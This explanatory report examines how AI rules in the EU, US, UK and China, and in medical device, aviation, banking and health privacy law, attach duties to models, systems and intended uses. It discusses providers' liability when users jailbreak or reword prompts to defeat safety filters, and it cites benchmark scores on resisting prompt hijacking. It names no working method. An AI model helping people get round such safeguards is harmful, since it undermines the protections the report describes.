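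Qureshi and colleagues report that even the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, ten times the Commission's threshold. This seems to be a mistake. That version has 1.4 billion weights, and with the 771 billion tokens they cite, the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. Their figure is much more plausible for the largest version, which has 98 billion weights. Only the smallest version is available to download, which makes it the hardest to control, while the others are behind an API with safety filters. Yet the smallest version appears to meet neither the compute threshold nor the language requirement, so dropping the language requirement would not be enough to include it.

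ESM3 arguably counts as general-purpose anyway. A recital says that models with at least a billion weights, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general, and the guidelines allow exceptions for versatile models below the threshold. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly, designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be designated. Finally, they propose adding biological models to the EU's export control list, which would treat weights as dangerous goods and restrict sending them abroad, but would not stop misuse within the EU.

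### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also selects models by computation, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If a small company and a large one each trained the same model, only the large one would need the framework.

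New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have come close to a safety standard for the model itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, with duties to publish safety information and report incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

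China requires more before release. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Unlike the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, these requirements set a standard of behaviour that a product can pass or fail. But the standard applies to the whole service, so a keyword filter can help a weak model pass.

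A company that builds a product on a filed model through an API can usually go through a simpler registration with the local authority, but it must show users the model's name and filing number. A model's approval so partly carries over to products built on it, which is close to what buyers of a "compliant model" hope for. The approval does not cover what the product's developers do themselves, as in the AlienChat case that Sun and colleagues describe.

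In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office issued guidance on the contract terms that December. Neutrality partly depends on the developer's intention, because the order bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors may show compliance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, and the order tells agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A vendor might therefore satisfy an agency with a system prompt that other customers of the same model never receive. The requirement applies only to federal purchases, so a model that fails it remains legal to sell to anyone else.

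### Forbidden tools

The duties described so far leave it lawful to possess the model. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 proposed making it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images. The definition covers anything "made or adapted" for that use, including information in electronic form, so weights files and adapters made for that purpose qualify. Possession would be an offence even if the person had never run the file or built a system around it.

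Of all the rules considered here, this one comes closest to making particular weights unlawful. Prosecutors still have to show that the tool was made or adapted to produce abuse images, because a general image model might be able to produce them without having been made or adapted for that purpose. The evidence might include the training images, the file's name or messages between the people who shared it. The weights can also be evidence, since an adapter that produces little except abuse images has few other plausible purposes.

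The EU bans systems that make intimate images without consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans cover a system with another purpose only if it foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council added that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate such material. That ability is therefore a reason to ban a system only if its safeguards are also weak.

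Before the amendment passed, there was disagreement over how much providers must do about determined misuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) includes the argument that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems, particularly in open-source AI. The final text partly adopts this position by requiring providers to consider only those foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. A reworded prompt that reliably defeats a filter would count against the provider, but substantial retraining of the weights by someone else probably would not.

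The provider's duty to correct misuse also depends partly on how it released the system, including whether it did so as open source. This suggests the legislators had downloadable systems in mind. But the ban refers to AI systems, so someone who publishes only the weights might argue that it does not apply, though that argument would not help against the UK offence.

Checking such a tool can require generating illegal images. The EU prohibition therefore allows testing and red-teaming where national law permits it. In November 2025 the UK government proposed a similar exception that would let approved developers and child protection groups test models before release.

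The intimate image ban also depends on consent, which no examination of the model could establish. A realistic nude image of an identifiable adult may be lawful if that person has explicitly consented to it and forbidden if they have not, even if the weights, the prompt and the image are the same.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Rytr shows that a rule can depend on how a company presents its product. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature that turned a few words of input into a detailed customer review, including details the user had not supplied. The FTC alleged in 2024 that some subscribers had produced thousands of these reviews, but it did not allege that Rytr had posted any fake reviews itself. The resulting order barred the company from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose.

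Rytr could have complied by removing the feature and keeping a general writing tool built on the same model. A subscriber could then have typed a request for a review and received much the same text. Neither the order nor its later reversal changed the model.

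## What conformity assessment certifies in a high-risk system

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also depend on how a company presents its product. Suppose the recruitment agency that downloaded the open-weight model decides to sell its CV-ranking tool to employers. The agency becomes the tool's provider, each employer is a deployer, and the model's developer is a component supplier. Before selling the first copy, the agency must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. This duty applies to such tools from 2 December 2027.

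### Purpose and classification

The agency first states the tool's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Authorities look for this in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. The agency might write that the tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Germany, from CVs in German, for recruiters who review every ranking. That statement determines most of the later work, because the agency must test the tool for those jobs, in that language and with such recruiters. The weights provide no evidence at this step, because the developer trained them for no particular use and the email tool runs on the same weights.

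The purpose then determines the risk class, and ranking CVs is on the Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add practical examples. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, these include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, and the rules cover selecting freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

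An exception covers systems that only do preparatory work, such as sorting documents, but the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains that it does not apply to systems that profile people. Rating applicants on their work history is profiling, so the agency cannot use the exception. A program that used the same weights to sort CVs by language could probably use it.

### Testing the tool

The agency must identify foreseeable risks to people's safety and rights, reduce them, and test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance. One risk of the CV tool is that the model rates women lower for warehouse jobs. The agency can check this by comparing the scores of paired CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Testing the weights provides evidence about this risk, although the scores also depend on the system prompt. A second risk is that busy recruiters will interview the top five candidates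 without reading the other CVs. The agency has to watch recruiters use the tool to assess that.

The data used for training and testing must be relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative, but the agency has never seen the developer's training data. Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that a company in this position relies on the developer's published training summary and documents only the data it controls, such as fine-tuning data and retrieval databases. This is a practical division of work, but the agency can't tell from a summary of web text whether the model learned a distorted picture of warehouse workers. It has to find that out with its own test data.

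Testing for ethnic bias may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR gives special protection. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to providers of other systems and of models. The model's developer may therefore test for this bias too, but the provision does not require it.

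Bias can also enter before the data reaches the model. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer et al., 2026) describes how software that converts CVs into structured profiles can lose qualifications when the layout or language is unusual. If the agency's software drops a Syrian diploma, the model ranks the applicant without it. An examiner who tested the weights on clean text would not detect this error.

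The tool must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the agency must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions. The weights matter most here, because an examiner who has the weights, the prompt and the settings can repeat the agency's tests. But measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and there is no agreed correct ranking of 200 applicants. If the agency uses past hiring decisions as the standard, a tool that copies the prejudices of past recruiters will score well.

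### Documents, oversight and a signature

The technical documentation describes the whole system, including its components, development, test results and human oversight measures. An examiner can use the weights to confirm which model the tool contains. Most of the other information comes from the agency's records, and the developer has to supply the account of the model's training.

Human oversight depends on the interface and the employer's staff. Recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and overrule it. The agency could have the model explain each ranking, for example by pointing out that an applicant has no forklift licence. But the explanation is generated by the same model and may not reflect what produced the score.

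The agency also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for design, testing, data, complaints and incidents. The weights have no bearing on whether the agency meets this requirement.

For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the provider's work. Among the Act's listed high-risk uses, this currently applies only to biometric systems, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026. The agency instead follows a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management system, checks its documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it developed the tool as documented. Nobody outside the agency has to examine the tool or its weights before it goes on sale.

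The agency then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. By signing, it takes responsibility for the tool as described in the documentation. Another company that builds its own CV tool on the same weights cannot rely on this declaration.

After the sale, the agency must collect information on how the tool performs and report serious incidents. If employers in one region start receiving CVs in a new format and the rankings get worse, the evidence is in the employers' records, not in the weights, which have not changed since the assessment.

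### The email tool

The software company that built an email tool on the same file needs no risk management system, representative test data, declaration, CE marking or registration under the Act, because drafting emails is not on the high-risk list. The agency has to look for any bias towards men's names in the weights, but the software company does not.

The company must still support its staff in learning about AI, and a tool that writes whole emails from a few notes probably has to mark its text as machine-generated in a form that software can detect. Companies whose tools were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. One common method slightly biases the choice of the next word in the software that runs the model, so even this duty need not affect the weights.

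### When the tool changes

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change to the system that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects its compliance or changes its intended purpose. Article 25 determines who counts as the provider afterwards.

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The agency fine-tunes the model every quarter, within limits it set in the original assessment | No new assessment |
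| The agency switches to the developer's next model without having planned for it | New assessment if the switch affects compliance |
| An employer fine-tunes the tool on its own past hiring decisions | If the modification is substantial, the employer becomes the provider and must assess the tool |
| A rival sells the unchanged tool under its own name | The rival takes on the provider's duties |
| A customer sets up the email tool to rank applicants | The customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

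The case in the first row is possible because the Act lets providers determine changes in advance. The agency could describe its quarterly training in the documentation and commit to releasing a new version only if accuracy stays above one threshold and the gap between men and women stays below another. One declaration could then cover a dozen weights files over three years. In the last row, a customer needs an assessment even though it changes no weights.

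Paul and Nandy give an example of a change that is easy to miss. A company assesses an advisory chatbot that uses a retrieval database. Three weeks later it rebuilds the database with updated documents, and the chatbot's rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9%. In their account, nobody reassesses the chatbot because the rebuild leaves the weights unchanged and so does not count as a substantial modification.

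That reading of the law is doubtful. The definition concerns changes to the system, and the database is part of the system. If the company did not plan for the rebuild and the additional errors take the chatbot below the required accuracy, the modification is substantial whether or not the weights changed. The example better illustrates a practical mistake, in which a team checks only the weights file for changes. Paul and Nandy propose an automatic check that would prevent this by comparing the current database with the version in the original assessment.

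AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem harder because their behaviour can change as they accumulate memories and feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace these changes.

If the agency sells its first copy before the high-risk rules start, further copies of the same type and model are exempt only until the agency significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council do not explain whether new weights count as a change of design. If they do, the agency has a reason to keep selling an old model when a better one is available.

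### What the agency can ask of the model's developer

The agency needs information that only the developer has, such as how the model was tested and where it tends to fail. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The generally acknowledged state of the art determines what the supplier must provide, so the agency cannot demand whatever it wants.

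Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this duty, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the provision therefore requires a developer that publishes such a model to make a written agreement with every company that builds it into a high-risk system. In practice, the developer doesn't know who has downloaded the model, and the provision does not specify what happens if the developer ignores the agency's request. A company that uses a model through an API, by contrast, has a contract through which it can demand information, but it cannot examine the weights.

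A separate rule applies when someone turns a company's system into a different high-risk system. If a customer converts the email tool into a CV ranker, the software company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the customer. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council specified that this help includes supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The software company can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that its tool may not be turned into a high-risk system.

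### Standards and deadlines

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data without defining either in numbers. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to provide the detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

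The first of these standards for the AI Act is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The first presumption of conformity available under the Act therefore concerns how a company is run.

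The standards closer to the model cover risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues report that all of these were still working drafts in early 2026. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

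The delay is one of the main reasons the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The legislators also cited the late creation of national authorities. Until the remaining standards are available, the agency must choose and justify its own thresholds.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify a model

Some vendors already advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should establish, maintain and improve a system for managing AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks regularly and acts on what it finds.

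The certificate therefore belongs to the organisation. If the agency replaces its model the week after the audit, the certificate remains valid as long as the agency follows its own procedures for the change. If a competitor without a certificate uses the same weights, the two organisations differ in how they are managed. The procedures may well make a good product more likely, but the auditor has not established that any particular product is accurate or fair.

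ISO/IEC 42001 also gives no presumption of conformity. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office found in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, which is why the standards bodies wrote EN 18286. Companies that already have ISO/IEC 42001 in place can use a mapping to the Act's obligations, according to *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a page from the British standards body BSI. Both standards concern management, and a company that follows either one must still meet the requirements for the product.

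### A trial self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out an assessment on a system that recognises emotions in faces, part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

The original model had only about 1,700 weights and its developers had stopped maintaining it, so the researchers rebuilt it. It chose the correct one of four emotions 54% of the time. In testing, the researchers then found a problem that the documentation had not revealed. The model gave its chosen emotion an average probability of only 27%, barely above the 25% that an even split between the four would give.

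The researchers then trained a larger model on more varied images, which they had labelled by apparent age, gender and race.

| Measure | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |

The new model passed the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The researchers had set a minimum accuracy of 60% and judged a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups acceptable, but the Act contains neither figure. They also counted the model's higher confidence as an improvement in reliability, but the model now appears overconfident, since its average confidence is about ten percentage points above its accuracy.

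For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.6%. The researchers accepted this because older people were not the installation's main audience, but noted that the problem would have to be solved before other uses. The same weights could therefore pass an assessment for use in an art gallery and fail one for use in a care home. Using them to read employees' emotions in an ordinary workplace has been illegal since February 2025, however accurate they are.

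Autischer and colleagues say their result does not establish legal conformity. They examined only two of the catalogue's six areas, and the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Emotion recognition also counts as a biometric use, and the Act lets providers of biometric systems assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or official substitutes for them. While these are lacking, a real provider would need a notified body to assess the system. The trial was mainly useful for development, because the questions led the researchers to run tests they would otherwise have skipped.

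### Scoring a model against the Act

Companies can also use online compliance checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Six scenarios, including a CV-screening tool, were run through eight questionnaires. The resulting reports often failed to establish the user's legal role or what was being assessed, and much of the advice only restated the law. The paper warns of a false sense of compliance.

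Most of these checkers rely on the user's description of a system. COMPL-AI, which researchers at ETH Zurich and others released in 2024, tests the model directly. Its developers translated the Act's broad principles, such as robustness, privacy and fairness, into technical requirements and matched these with existing benchmarks. A model answers the benchmark questions and receives scores between 0 and 1.

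The developers tested 12 language models and found weaknesses, especially in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Reuters reported in October 2024 that models from several leading companies averaged 0.75 or more, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus highest at 0.89. Some individual scores were much lower, such as 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on avoiding discriminatory output and 0.42 for Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat on resisting prompt hijacking. These models are all old now, but the method can be applied to new ones.

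COMPL-AI comes closer than any of the procedures above to assessing a model on its own, and its results are useful for comparing models before choosing one. The agency could have used them to rule out a severely discriminatory model. But the scores are mostly based on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the developer of a bare model does not have to meet. The Act also sets no pass mark, so a score of 0.89 is neither compliant nor non-compliant. An average score can also hide a failure, because good privacy can offset poor fairness, whereas a provider has to meet every requirement.

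The score also does not account for the system's intended purpose. A benchmark on stereotypes in English sentences does not test how a model ranks German warehouse workers. Nor can it show whether the software drops foreign diplomas or whether recruiters never read past the fifth name.

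## How medicine, aviation, banking and health privacy rules treat models

US medical device law, like the AI Act's procedure for high-risk systems, starts from a stated purpose. Suppose a company starts selling the hospital's triage adviser to American emergency departments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if they can independently review the basis for its advice, and a nurse with a full waiting room may not have time to do that. The company should therefore expect to need FDA authorisation.

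### The triage adviser before the FDA

The FDA reviews a device for its intended use. The company might state that the adviser assigns adults arriving at an emergency department to one of five urgency levels, and that a nurse confirms each assignment. It would have to show how often the adviser ranks a dangerously ill patient too low, using patients like those it will assess in practice. To sell the adviser for children as well, the company would need evidence from children, even if the weights stayed the same. The developer of the underlying open-weight model needs no authorisation as long as it does not offer the model for a medical purpose.

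A fixed, or "locked", algorithm always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. Freezing a language model's weights is not enough to lock it. At a temperature above zero, the adviser could put the same patient at level two on one attempt and level three on the next, so the company would also have to control the settings. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after release, so within months hospitals could be using a version that the FDA never reviewed.

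Manufacturers ordinarily have to make a new submission when they significantly modify a device the FDA has already authorised (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). That discourages a company from improving a model it could retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan avoids the repeated submissions by letting the FDA authorise future modifications as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA's current guidance on these plans, issued in August 2025, covers all three main routes to market: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, and De Novo review for new types of device with lower risk (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

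In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The triage company could propose retraining the adviser twice a year on records from its customers' hospitals. It could commit to releasing a new version only if, on records not used for training, the adviser ranks fewer than 2% of critically ill patients too low, both overall and in each age group. Extending the adviser to children would need a new submission. Replacing the underlying model with the developer's next one probably would too, because the company could hardly describe that model in advance.

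Under such a plan, the FDA authorises weights that do not exist yet. It bases its decision on the procedure for producing them and the limits they must meet, so someone who later examines a weights file also needs the company's test records to know whether the authorisation covers it.

The FDA authorised a device with such a plan, Caption Guidance, in February 2020. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and when the image is good enough. The authorisation covered its use on adults with one company's ultrasound machine. In one of the studies behind the application, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned patients using the software, and cardiologists judged the images. The study tested the nurses, the software and the machine together. A test of the network on stored images could not have shown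 whether a nurse could follow its instructions.

### The same adviser in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose. It places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A triage adviser would probably fall into one of the two highest classes, so a notified body would have to assess it before sale.

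The AI Act adds its own requirements for data, oversight and documentation. To avoid two parallel procedures, it has the notified body check these as part of the medical device assessment and lets the manufacturer combine the documents. The AI Act also lets a provider specify later changes in advance, much as the FDA does, but the Medical Device Regulation has no express equivalent. A company that retrains its adviser as planned might therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need the notified body's approval under device law.

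A hospital that builds an adviser for its own patients may not need a notified body. The Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, if the institution can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs and documents the device's safety. The adviser would still be high-risk under the AI Act, because emergency triage is on the Act's list. Two hospitals could use identical weights for identical decisions, and a notified body would assess the adviser only for the hospital that bought it.

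### Why aircraft software has no certificate of its own

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tie software approval more closely to the installation than medical regulators do. Embedded Computing Design's *Testing safety-certifiable software* explains that authorities certify only aircraft, engines and propellers as aeronautical products, and approve software for a given installation. They can also authorise equipment, such as a navigation unit, together with its software, but the unit still needs approval for installation in an aircraft.

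Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, attributes this practice to experience, because many dangerous situations arise from unexpected interactions between systems that engineers had thought were separate. In one incident, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused the slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, to retract during take-off. A test of the slat controls alone could easily have missed this problem.

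In a later and much worse case, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its specification required, but the specification was unsafe for an aircraft in which a single sensor could trigger the software and the pilots did not know how to respond.

Aviation engineers start from the consequences of a failure and work out how rare it must be. A catastrophic failure must be so improbable that nobody expects it during the whole service life of an aircraft type, which in practice means less than one in a billion flight hours. Rushby shows where this figure could come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures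 each, then each of these 100 failures may occur at most once in 100 × 10 million, or a billion, hours.

Nobody can test software for a billion hours, so the industry guideline, DO-178C, calls for evidence that developers have implemented the requirements correctly. More evidence is needed where a failure would be worse, with five levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, developers had to meet 66 objectives at level A and 28 at level D. The level depends on what the software does in the aircraft, so the same display program needs far more evidence if it shows airspeed than if it shows the cabin temperature.

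One of the main objectives is traceability. If an autopilot must disconnect when the pilot pushes hard on the controls, an assessor can follow that requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check them.

### Trained models in the cockpit

In conventional software, engineers write detailed requirements and derive the code from them. Trained models break this chain because their weights take the place of the detailed requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a neural network with thousands of weights, each used in simple arithmetic that nobody can trace to a higher-level requirement. An assessor who reads the weights learns almost nothing about whether the aircraft will fly safely.

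The FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned model stays the same in operation. Its designer can train an improved version on data collected in flight, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. A learning model changes during operation, so nobody can assess each version, and the FAA treats this as a research problem. The agency expects its general regulations to be adequate for learned models but considers its existing software guidance inadequate. Meanwhile, it decides what evidence is needed project by project, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. At the end of September 2026, it had no draft aircraft certification policy open for comment.

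The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the missing technical guidance. A presentation of their draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, which assessors treat as a single entity. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the constituent would include the code that crops and resizes each image. This is wider than Sun and colleagues' proposed definition of a model, and the wider scope is justified because an error in resizing could make a network with sound weights misplace the runway.

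The constituent is the closest thing in aviation to a model that assessors can judge as a unit, but they must first know what it does in the aircraft. The draft requires a system-level hazard assessment. It applies only to levels C and below, which excludes any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and it covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. The bodies had aimed to publish it in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development.

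Europe is further ahead with binding rules. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that a second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says it expects proof, among other evidence, that a system performs its intended function within a declared operational domain. A runway detector's domain might be paved runways in daylight, with visibility above a stated minimum. Snow could take the aircraft outside that domain without any change to the weights.

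EASA also expects to see how developers chose and labelled the training data, because it considers a model's behaviour inseparable from the data and the learning process. An authority that received only the weights and good test results would therefore lack part of the evidence. The data matter in practice because they take over part of the role of requirements, and Rushby found that nearly all the flight software failures he knew of came from faulty requirements, not programming errors. A data set with no pictures of wet runways could leave the same kind of gap, and a test set with the same omission would not reveal it.

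EASA proposes to consider how far people rely on the output of tools that engineers and airlines use on the ground. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces, but the same tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk if an airline acts on its output unchecked in a safety-related task.

### Banks and the misuse of sound models

American banks use statistical models to set loan terms, detect fraud and estimate losses. Banks decide for themselves whether most of these models are good enough, and supervisors review how they decided. From 2011 the main guidance was a letter called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It attributed the risk of using models to errors in the model and incorrect use of a sound one.

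On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, a letter with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attached. The agencies still warn that an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. The letter is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the letter keeps the foundations of the 2011 framework but is more explicitly risk-based and less prescriptive.

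Validation has three parts in the new guidance. For a model that predicts which customers will default on car loans, validators first examine its conceptual soundness, including the choice of data and assumptions. They then compare its predictions with actual defaults. If it predicted that 2% of a group would default and 5% did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it. After that, the bank keeps monitoring the model, because a rise in unemployment can make it inaccurate even if the model itself hasn't changed.

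If the bank wants to use the model for mortgages, the earlier validation covers only part of the risk. A mortgage may run for 30 years, and a house does not lose value the way a car does. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies call it sound practice to further analyze the new use and its limits. Validation should also be more thorough when more is at stake. A bank that uses the car loan model for a tenth of its lending has reason to test it more rigorously than one that uses it for a small pilot.

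Banks often buy models from vendors, who may refuse to disclose the code or the training data. The agencies still expect a bank to understand how the model works and to use its own results to check that the model stays accurate and suits the purpose. A vendor's validation report can help, but it cannot show how the model performs on the bank's own customers.

The new letter excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". If the bank replaced its car loan model with the open-weight language model, it would have to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. For now, banks have to sort out many of the problems themselves, as American Banker complains in *Regulators' guidance on model risk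 leaves many questions unanswered*.

The agencies also say that the letter contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. A vendor that advertises an "SR 11-7 compliant" model in December 2026 is citing guidance that no longer exists, and the replacement contains no binding standard for a model to meet.

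### What "HIPAA-compliant" can truthfully mean

American healthcare companies often see a similar claim about privacy. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 and its rules govern how "covered entities" and their "business associates" use, share and protect identifiable patient information. Covered entities are health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and most doctors and hospitals. Business associates are companies that handle patient information on a covered entity's behalf. If the rules didn't bind business associates, a hospital could escape them by handing its records to a contractor.

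HIPAA's duties depend on the relationship between the parties, not on the technology. If a patient types her symptoms into a general chatbot, HIPAA usually doesn't apply to the company that runs it. If a nurse types the same symptoms into a service the company provides to a hospital, the company is a business associate. It must sign a contract with the hospital and protect the information, even if both services run on the same weights.

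The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rules, says in *What You Should Know About OCR HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance Materials* that it does "not certify any persons or products as 'HIPAA compliant'". An AI vendor that claims compliance is reporting its own assessment, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' guide *How Healthcare Organizations Must Vet AI Vendors That Overstate Their Compliance*, which adds that some AI products cannot satisfy HIPAA as built. AAPC's *Don't Be Fooled by Vendors' HIPAA Compliant Labels* quotes HHS guidance that private certificates do not relieve covered entities of their duties, and that HHS may still find a violation afterwards. The rules require covered entities to regularly evaluate their own security policies and procedures.

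Falsely claiming HIPAA compliance carries its own risk. The World Privacy Forum cites Federal Trade Commission guidance against misleading claims of HIPAA compliance and the Commission's complaint against the online therapy company BetterHelp over a deceptive HIPAA seal.

A vendor that offers a hospital a model through an API can truthfully say that it will sign the required contract, restrict access to prompts, encrypt them, and use them only as the contract allows. These are all commitments about the service. If the vendor began keeping the hospital's prompts to train its next model without permission, its claim would become false even though the current model's weights had not changed.

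A developer that only publishes weights for download never receives the hospital's records, so supplying the file does not make it a business associate under HIPAA. It could truthfully say that it trained the model without identifiable patient information, which is an origin claim. HIPAA lets the holder of records de-identify them before training by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Neither method would make the hospital that downloads the model compliant, because the hospital must still control who sees the prompts and answers.

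The contents of the weights begin to matter if the hospital fine-tunes the model on its patients' records. If the new weights can reproduce a patient's diagnosis, sending them to another company could amount to disclosing that diagnosis. The hospital would then need to test the model for memorised records, much as researchers have tested models for memorised books. A claim that was true of the downloaded weights might no longer hold after fine-tuning.

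### New weights or a new use

The four sectors differ most clearly in how they respond when an organisation changes only a model's weights or only its use.

| Sector | New weights, same use | Same weights, new use |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (FDA) | New submission if the change is significant, unless an authorised plan covers it | New submission if the intended use changes significantly |
| Aviation | Safety assurance for the new version | Approval for the new installation |
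| Banking | The bank decides how much to revalidate | Further analysis before the bank extends the use |
| Health privacy | No new duty, unless the training used patient records | New check of who receives the records, and for what purpose |

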